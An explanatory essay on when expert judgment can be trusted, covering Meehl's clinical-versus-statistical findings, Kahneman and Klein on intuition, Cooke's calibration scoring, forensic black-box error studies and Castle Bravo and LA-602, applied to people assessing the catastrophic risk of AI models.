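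Memory is also selective. A statistician can fit a rule to every case on file, while a professional learns from the cases that come to mind and may never find out what happened in many of the others. The outcomes professionals do see can also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them. He would have remembered the resulting cases as evidence that his intuition was excellent.

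### Can experts spot the exceptions?

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on rules. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than the formula. An AI assessor could similarly argue that a model's good test scores don't matter because it behaves oddly in a way that no scoring rule covers.

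In the equation, knowledge of broken legs belongs in C. For the expert in the example to be as accurate as the formula that copies their weights, C would have to be about 0.28, which means the expert would need to be fairly good at predicting when the outcome will differ from what the usual facts suggest.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study by Leli and Filskov that compared clinicians with a decision rule in diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. The rule was right in 83% of new cases, experienced clinicians in 58% and inexperienced ones in 63%. When clinicians could see the rule's answer and override it, the experienced group improved to 75% and the inexperienced group to 68%, but both would have done better if they had always accepted the rule's answer.

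Dawes and colleagues conclude that clinicians see too many exceptions to rules. When there are only two possible answers, overriding a rule helps only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides it 20 times and catches eight of its 20 mistakes. That shows real insight, but the other 12 overrides turn right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

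Experts' extra knowledge may be more useful if a formula decides how much weight it gets. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a project to predict the results of clinical trials for vaccines and treatments, in which a statistical model was more accurate when it included human forecasts. But in the self-injury study, adding the therapists' predictions to the program did not improve it. Experts sometimes know something that is missing from the data, but they cannot reliably tell when.

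### What experience and confidence are worth

Clinicians with more experience are only slightly more accurate than those with less. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found a reliable advantage of 0.12 standard deviations for the more experienced. If accuracy follows a bell curve, this means a typical experienced clinician is more accurate than about 55% of the less experienced ones. Later research found nearly the same advantage.

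Confidence can increase with almost no gain in accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes an experiment Stuart Oskamp published in 1965, in which 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates read a case study of a real patient. They read it in four installments and answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions after each one. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53% as they read more, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%.

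According to Kahneman and Klein, people tend to feel sure when their information fits together into a consistent story, whether or not the information is any good. Ten weak reports that repeat each other can therefore create a lot of confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but the feeling did not go away. He later called it the "illusion of validity".

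Clinicians' confidence is weakly related to their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) analyzed 36 studies with 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between the two, which was higher than earlier writers had assumed but still small. Suppose that half of all judgments are right and that clinicians feel sure about half of them. With a correlation of 0.15, the judgments they feel sure about are right 57.5% of the time and the rest 42.5%, so feeling sure has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35. In the self-injury study, the therapists' confidence had no detectable relationship with their accuracy.

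Very confident people are usually overconfident. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that predictions people make with 90% confidence typically come true just 70% of the time. Organizations can be much further off. Before Challenger exploded on the 25th space shuttle mission, NASA officially estimated one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. If that had been right, the chance of a catastrophic failure within 25 missions would have been about 1 in 4,000. The textbook points out that the official figure doesn't show whether NASA was really so sure or just needed to appear so.

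Professionals do not seem to have accepted these findings. *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* reports that most clinicians who combine several kinds of information in their heads think they are more accurate than a statistical method or AI.

### Forecasters, firefighters and nurses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock carried out the best-known test of experts on world affairs. Over about two decades, 284 experts gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates about political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced people were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making long-term political forecasts. They blame the task rather than the experts, because the history of the 20th century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, and nobody could have predicted that they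 would not be.

Later work by Tetlock and others showed that some people can forecast political events well. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. The team that included Mellers and Tetlock collected forecasts from volunteers around the world and won every year. Each year it put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite groups. Training in probability made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. Mellers and colleagues were surprised to find that more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite groups came from reducing noise, the same inconsistency that makes clinicians less accurate than formulas.

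These results are consistent with Tetlock's earlier ones. Forecasters in the tournament predicted specific events and learned how they had done soon after each outcome was known. The organizers also chose the superforecasters by their scores, and job titles and years of experience would not have identified them.

Klein had spent his career studying professionals whose intuition seemed to work. He and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. The researchers had expected them to compare two plans before acting. Over more than a decade of fighting fires, the commanders had learned to recognize how flames would spread and when a house might collapse.

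Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of these signs were the opposite of those seen in infected adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training program.

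The evidence for these skills is less precise than the evidence against clinicians. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues, so their studies rarely show how often a commander or nurse was wrong. They also compare experts with other people, whereas Meehl's successors compare them with the best available formula. A nurse could be much more accurate than a beginner but still less accurate than a formula.

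*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* compares forecasts with outcomes for 1,833 patients in palliative care. On average, doctors put the chance of surviving for more than a day at 95.5% and nurses at 96.4%, while 97.5% of the patients survived that long. The clinicians could also tell which patients were at greater risk, since those they gave lower chances died sooner. People who make forecasts like these find out within days or weeks whether they were right.

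### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and he and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An infection in a newborn produces early signs, and a nurse who suspects one soon finds out whether the suspicion was right. A stock trader has no such cues to learn, because a share price already reflects any public signs that it is about to rise.

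An expert can meet both conditions for one task and fail them for another that looks similar. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at noticing fraud. Experienced firefighters can lack the expertise they need in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Experts cannot reliably judge from their feeling of confidence whether they have moved from a task they know to one they don't, and observers also have difficulty telling.

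An AI assessor who judges the risk of catastrophe does badly on both conditions. Regular cues may well exist. For example, a model that cannot write working code is unlikely to attack a power grid by itself. But nobody has a set of models that caused catastrophes to compare with similar models that did not, so assessors cannot learn which of the many signs they see in testing matter most.

The feedback is even worse. A model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe will most likely cause none, so an assessor who wrongly called it safe will usually appear to have been right. If the assessor calls a model dangerous and the company doesn't release it, nobody learns what would have happened. An assessor could therefore spend ten years in this job and become more confident without becoming more accurate. The same applies to an assessor who feels certain that a model will cause a disaster.

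Assessors do get quick, clear feedback on narrower questions, such as whether a model will complete a particular hacking exercise or whether a trick will get past its safeguards, so they can become very good at answering them. They and the people who listen to them may then mistakenly place the same trust in their opinions about catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem among financial analysts, who may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced.

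Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but their argument can also apply to AI assessors who run tests and write long reports. The clinicians in Meehl's studies also had test results, and Tetlock's experts had time to think. Assessors still need judgment to interpret their tests, and if no tested rule exists for this step, their interpretation is a clinical prediction in Meehl's sense.

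### Why a formula cannot simply replace the assessor

Meehl's research suggests using a rule instead of an expert where possible. Kahneman and Klein say that building one requires, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make the rule obsolete. Banks can use rules for personal loans because they have records of many borrowers who did or did not repay, and according to Kahneman and Klein, this has made decisions fairer and faster. For catastrophes caused by AI, we have no comparable past outcomes to fit a rule to, and the models keep changing.

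Political forecasters have a milder version of the same problem. Mellers and colleagues point out that psychiatrists can draw on data from thousands of patients, while analysts predicting the effects of the Syrian civil war had only that one case. They could compare it with other civil wars, but these are less common than psychiatric patients and differ more from each other. This is why people still make most geopolitical forecasts.

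Some statistical methods do not need past outcomes. A company could follow Goldberg and build a formula from its assessors' own verdicts on many real or invented models, or it could average the verdicts of several assessors. Both methods reduce noise, and Mellers and colleagues report that almost all the benefit of averaging forecasts comes from this reduction. Neither method can correct a mistake that all the assessors share, such as a false belief that a certain test result means a model is safe.

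## What does a track record prove, and how long must it be?

Finding a mistake that all the assessors share requires comparing their verdicts with what turned out to be true. The comparison is most useful if the assessors stated their verdicts before anyone knew the answers, someone else checked the outcomes, and the cases include both dangerous and harmless systems.

Experts who choose afterwards which of their judgments to count will tend to pick the good ones, and experts who check their own work may never learn of their errors. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million, citing 11 million identifications in 11 years and one known mistake. In its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) objects that this figure assumes every mistake had been discovered.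 In ordinary casework, examiners rarely learn the right answer. Similarly, an assessor who has cleared 40 AI models and knows of no disaster may have made errors that nobody has discovered.

A track record needs both dangerous and harmless cases because they reveal different errors. An assessor's false-assurance rate can be measured only on systems that were in fact dangerous. A hundred correct "safe" verdicts on harmless systems don't help measure it, since someone who calls everything safe would have the same record. Harmless cases are still needed to reveal false alarms, because an assessor who calls everything dangerous would never give a false assurance.

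Error rates are easy to get wrong by dividing by the wrong number. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) found that examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people. The National Institute of Justice later explained this as one mistake per 1,000 declared matches. The error rate among declared matches was actually 0.2% in this study, and it depends on how many of the pairs really matched.

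### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an assessor has judged n dangerous systems and called none of them safe. If the assessor's true false-assurance rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

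If an assessor correctly identifies all of ten dangerous systems, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is about 26%, so they could still be missing one dangerous system in four. It takes 59 cases without a miss to bring the limit down to 5%. For longer records with no misses, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. PCAST wants expert witnesses to tell juries this limit, because the error rate could be as high as 3% even when a study finds no errors in 100 tests.

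The table applies the limit to the company that thought its model had a 20% chance of being dangerous. It assumes that the assessor clears 95% of safe systems and, to be cautious, misses dangerous ones as often as the limit allows.

| Dangerous cases, none missed | Upper limit on the false-assurance rate | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.7 | 6.4% |
| 20 | 14% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
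| 59 | 5% | 19 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 32 | 0.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 95 | 0.3% |

The trusted expert in the original example had a false-assurance rate of 5%. Supporting that figure takes 59 dangerous cases without a miss, or 93 with one miss. If 5% of all systems are dangerous, an assessor would have to judge about 1,180 systems to encounter 59 dangerous ones, unless someone deliberately built dangerous test cases. An assessor who claims to catch 99.9% of dangerous systems would need to judge about 3,000 dangerous systems without a miss.

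The 26% upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. A listener who began by thinking every false-assurance rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 8% after ten dangerous cases without a miss. Even a very short record can nearly rule out complete ignorance. The uninformed expert in the earlier example called 90% of all systems safe and would correctly flag two dangerous systems in a row only 1% of the time, while the informed expert would do so 90% of the time. If the company began with a 50% chance that its expert was informed, two such successes would raise it to 99%. But it takes a long record to distinguish an expert who misses 5% of dangerous systems from one who misses 20%.

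The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty-nine versions of the same dangerous model, all with the same telltale flaw, are closer to one independent case than to 59.

### Cooke's model: a track record made to order

Some experts have to estimate quantities nobody has kept a record of, such as how much a melting ice sheet will add to sea levels. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to create a small record, which Cooke developed into the *classical model*. Experts answer the *target questions* the organizers care about and *seed questions* from the same field. The organizers know the answers to the seed questions or will learn them soon, but the experts do not know them. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how the answers are scored.

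For every question, the expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers mark off four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

The first score measures calibration. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. About one true value should fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. If three do, the expert may just have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated expert would do this badly 7% of the time. For four misses the probability is 1%, and for five it is 0.2%. The actual score uses all four intervals and starts from this statistic:

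T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of true values that should fall in interval k, and sₖ is the share that did. T is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values scores 1. An overconfident expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a T of about 12.4 and scores 0.006.

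An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the second score, for information, rewards narrow ones. For the proportion of a population exposed to a hazard, a range of 5% to 10% gets a higher information score than a range of 3% to 90%. The model multiplies each expert's two scores. Information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so narrow ranges cannot make up for bad calibration. Experts below a cutoff get no weight. The model averages the probability distributions of the rest, weighted by their combined scores.

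Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that ship-borne invasive species have done to the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions about figures the government had not yet published, such as that year's commercial fish catch. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to a few billionths. The study gave weight to only two of them, whose combined judgment had a calibration score of 0.93. An equal average of all nine scored 0.04 and had wider ranges.

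Such gaps between qualified people are common. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. A review of six panels, cited by Colson and Cooke, found that experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance on the questions.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

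Cooke's weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 early studies when researchers scored both on the seed questions. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison measured success with Cooke's own formula and used the same questions that had set the weights. Reusing those questions favors Cooke's weighting because the weights were based on how well experts answered them.

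Out-of-sample tests are fairer because researchers calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and check them on the others. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 later studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win this often less than one time in a thousand. The test still isn't very precise for any single study, because most had about ten seed questions, and splitting ten leaves few for setting the weights or few for checking them.

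The target questions are a bigger problem. Researchers later learned the true answers in only two of the 45 early studies and in none of the 33 later ones. This is unsurprising, because people turn to experts when they cannot get the answer another way. The evidence for the classical model therefore comes almost entirely from seed questions, and organizers have to argue that experts who do well on those will also do well on the targets. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, do not work as seeds, because experts answer them no better than other people and their scores don't predict how they do in their own field. For an AI assessor, a seed question might ask how many of 50 hacking exercises a new model will complete, which is still very different from forecasting a catastrophe.

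Critics have also questioned whether ten or so questions are enough to rank experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. It also cites several studies in which equal weights did as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Others object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that experts do not always maximize their expected score by stating what they really believe. Colson and Cooke reply that they do when the number of questions is large, but this does little to answer the objection when there are only ten.

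A track record provides even less evidence when its questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, considers seed questions that share a common cause, such as those about the same economic indicator in several regions. One unexpected recession can make a well-calibrated expert wrong about all of them. In simulations of such cases, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these estimates depend on how one models the connections. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

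An experiment with AI models in place of human experts suggests how much a longer track record helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several language models' answers to academic questions. The panel was right 85.9% of the time with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty. A simpler method, global weighting, was right 86.5% of the time with five seed questions but barely improved with more.

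Even the critics who doubt the weights mostly accept that checking experts' performance is useful. Calibration scores vary so widely that ten questions are enough to identify the worst experts, though they cannot reliably distinguish good experts from fairly good ones.

### What happened when a profession had to measure its errors

Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, bullets, hairs or shoeprints to judge whether two samples have the same source. For most of the 20th century, courts accepted their word because of their training and experience. DNA testing later made it possible to check some of their conclusions. In 2002, the FBI re-examined 80 pairs of hairs that its examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope, and nine came from different people. A later review of FBI testimony about hairs found scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the trials where prosecutors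 had used such testimony against a defendant.

PCAST's report sets out what would count as evidence that such methods work. It distinguishes objective methods, in which an examiner follows exact rules, from subjective ones, which depend on human judgment. Scientists can validate an objective method, such as the DNA analysis of a sample from one person, by testing each step. For subjective methods, PCAST demands *black-box studies*, in which many examiners judge many samples whose right answers only the researchers know. The researchers count the examiners' mistakes without considering how the examiners think.

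PCAST held that nothing could replace such measurements, not even experience, certificates or agreement within the profession. In 2016, a judge in Washington, DC, wrote that an examiner's certainty about a bullet match had "the same probative value as the vision of a psychic".

A study's design can easily make examiners look more accurate than they are. In some firearms studies, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the options, so examiners could work by elimination. PCAST estimated that such studies understated the rate of false matches by a factor of more than 100. Counting inconclusive answers can also hide errors. If a method gives 990 inconclusive results and ten false matches in 1,000 tests, its error rate is 1% across all tests but 100% across the tests where it gives an answer. PCAST therefore wants researchers to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, fix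 their analysis in advance, use samples as difficult as those in real cases, and have no stake in the result. It also wants separate groups to repeat the work.

People behave differently when they know they are taking a test. PCAST mentions a better approach from US airport security, where testers send weapons through the scanners in ordinary-looking luggage. Forensic laboratories rarely do anything similar, and the president of the leading company that tests American examiners has said "easy tests are favored by the community".

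### The fingerprint study

Ulery and colleagues, who worked for the FBI and the nonprofit Noblis, ran the best-known black-box study. They recruited 169 fingerprint examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints, drawn from a pool of 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different people. The researchers searched a database of 58 million people for prints that looked alike, to make the pairs from different people hard to tell apart. The examiners had several weeks to finish and knew they were being tested.

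In one study, fingerprint examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people. Five examiners made these six errors, and no two made the same one, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught them. Examiners made the opposite error much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of matching pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. More experienced examiners were not measurably more accurate.

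PCAST excluded inconclusive answers and estimated one false match in 604 comparisons, with an upper limit of one in 306. The upper limit was one in 18 for a smaller study by another crime laboratory. Mock jurors in an online experiment guessed that the rate was one in 5.5 million.

These figures describe examiners as a group. Each person compared only about 33 pairs from different people, and for someone who made no errors in 33 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 8.7%. A profession can therefore build a convincing record long before any of its members can, but only if the members perform alike. A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they may not. It tested 156 examiners and found false matches in 0.2% of responses to prints from different people, and one participant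 made most of those errors. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that the study had 11,394 such responses, so one person could change the result considerably even in a sample of that size.

Firearms examiners have since produced similar numbers. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons, with false-match rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. A few examiners again made most of the errors.

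Researchers have also measured consistency. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated roughly 90% of their decisions. However, *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* warns against treating such consistency as accuracy.

### Objections from prosecutors and examiners

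The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016), which represents American prosecutors, complained that PCAST had "unilaterally imposed" its criteria. It also argued that PCAST was wrong to treat forensic comparison as a branch of measurement science and that only courts can decide which evidence to admit. The FBI (2016) accused PCAST of inventing its own standard and not explaining how many studies would be enough. The Justice Department said PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies.

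PCAST (2017) reports that when it invited its critics to send whatever it had missed, 26 organizations and individuals replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. The Justice Department eventually said it had no further studies to offer. Several forensic organizations maintained that a method could be valid without such a test, but none described another way to show that a subjective method works. One group pointed out that doctors often rely on experience. PCAST answered that doctors act with a patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, but this legal distinction doesn't show that the doctors are right.

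Fingerprint specialists worried that black-box studies would use up the money for research into how examiners reach their decisions. PCAST partly agreed, saying that once a subjective method has a measured error rate, money is better spent on developing an objective replacement.

Other critics think PCAST asked for too little. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, note that PCAST approved fingerprint comparison based on two black-box studies. They accept that examiners can be very accurate, but examiners share no rule for how many matching features are enough. An average error rate therefore covers a mix of personal methods, and nobody knows which one a particular witness used. Reported false-match rates range from below 1% to 18%, depending on the conditions. AI assessors who each use their own method would have the same difficulty relying on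 their colleagues' track record.

The FBI was right that PCAST had no principled basis for the number of studies it required. The zero-miss formula does not provide one either, because it measures how strong a record is, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. But this objection applies only to PCAST's threshold and does not support examiners who have never measured their errors.

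### Where the legal standard stands

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. When PCAST wrote its report, the rule already required experts to use reliable principles and methods and to apply them reliably to the case, but some judges left doubts about reliability to the jury. An amendment in force since December 2023 makes explicit that the side calling the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. It also requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the methods, which gives judges a reason to exclude conclusions that go further than the evidence allows.

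The rule does not require a black-box study or set a maximum error rate. But in its explanatory note, the committee that drafted the amendment advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible. It also says that forensic experts who use subjective methods should not claim to be 100% certain.

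## Can understanding how a system works replace a track record?

A locksmith who has taken a lock apart can tell which keys will open it, including keys that nobody has cut yet. An ordinary lock contains a row of pins, and the cylinder turns only if the key lifts every pin to the right height. The locksmith knows that the depth of each cut matters and the color of the key doesn't, and can predict that a key with one cut a millimeter too deep won't work. Someone who has only watched other people try keys would need a long record to make such predictions, and could still be wrong about a new kind of key.

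An assessor who understood an AI model as well as the locksmith understands a lock could judge it without any record on similar models. The judgment would rest on how the model's parts behave, so the model as a whole would not have to resemble earlier ones. But the locksmith has to know the height of every pin and how the pins, springs and cylinder interact, and the lock must contain nothing else that matters. This last condition is the hardest to check, because examining the pins, however carefully, will not reveal a hidden bolt elsewhere in the door.

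### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had no past cases to consult when they considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they react with each other, and air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made the nearby air hot enough for these reactions, and they heated the next layer of air enough to react too, the burning could spread around the world.

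In a 1946 report known as LA-602, three Manhattan Project scientists examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy a region of hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation, since the burning can spread only if the gains are larger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

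Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They gave each nucleus a target area of two barns, the unit nuclear physicists use for such areas, and assumed that every hit caused a reaction. Measured values for nitrogen's reactions with smaller particles had reached only about an eighth of a barn. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, at a temperature so high that a fission bomb would have needed more than a thousand tonnes of fuel to heat enough air.

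The argument is persuasive because it requires only a limit on each unknown quantity. The scientists still called for more work because their argument was complex and good experimental data was lacking. They also saw a remote possibility that air might burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analyzed. Hundreds of atmospheric nuclear tests have since supported their conclusion.

### What the designers of Castle Bravo left out

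Los Alamos, which produced LA-602, also designed the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini on March 1, 1954, under the name Castle Bravo. Its fuel was a lithium compound, and 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion*. The rest was mainly lithium-7. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons. Brookings gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as six to seven.

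The designers had expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically, and lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But neutrons from the explosion also turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains. The extra tritium made the explosion more than twice as powerful as planned. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

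The designers of Castle Bravo were excellent physicists working on a problem with obvious dangers, and most of what they believed about the bomb was true. Rechecking their figures for lithium-6 would not have revealed the mistake. An error of the same size and direction in LA-602 would have wiped out its margin of 1.6. LA-602's conclusion would probably still have held, because its calculations already exaggerated the reactions and no bomb could produce the worst-case temperature. The Castle Bravo designers had no such margin because they were trying to predict the yield.

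### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem with very small risk estimates. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are calculating its probability if their argument is sound. A listener also needs to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

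P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, at one in a thousand. Then:

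P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. About 99.9% of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If the experts refined their calculation and lowered their figure to one in a trillion, the reader's estimate would fall by only 0.1%. The formula has the same structure as the earlier one for an expert who might be uninformed, but here the doubt is about the argument, so it applies even to an expert of proven skill.

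*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about the danger of black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at a conference in Oxford. The chance that a human argument is wrong is never anywhere near that small.

#### How often are such arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory but an inadequate model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, after one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. An argument is sound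 only if it avoids all three kinds of error:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

With probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, for example, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2%.

Rough evidence suggests that an error rate of one in a thousand is often too optimistic. An analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Ord and colleagues recognize that these tasks are very different from a physicist's risk analysis, but they doubt that physicists are many orders of magnitude more reliable.

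Longer arguments have more places for an error. One analysis of an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of the collider destroying the Earth was less than two in a billion. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

The safety case for that accelerator had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis still found a yearly risk below one in a trillion.

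#### Objections to the formula

The accelerator's history suggests the objection that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The danger from a flaw therefore depends on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this is for the LHC, so they calculate how low it would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000. Since the disaster would kill everyone (6.5 billion people at the time), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the risk was that low without further argument.

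A physicist could reasonably reply that most machines don't destroy the world, whether or not anyone has made a good argument that they won't. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that the disagreement isn't about the experts' one-in-a-billion figure.

Another objection, that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate, holds for moderate probabilities but not for very small ones. If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the true risk could easily be much higher but can hardly be much lower in absolute terms.

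Ord and colleagues also consider that their own reasoning may be mistaken. If there is a 90% chance that people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they should raise it to one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million.

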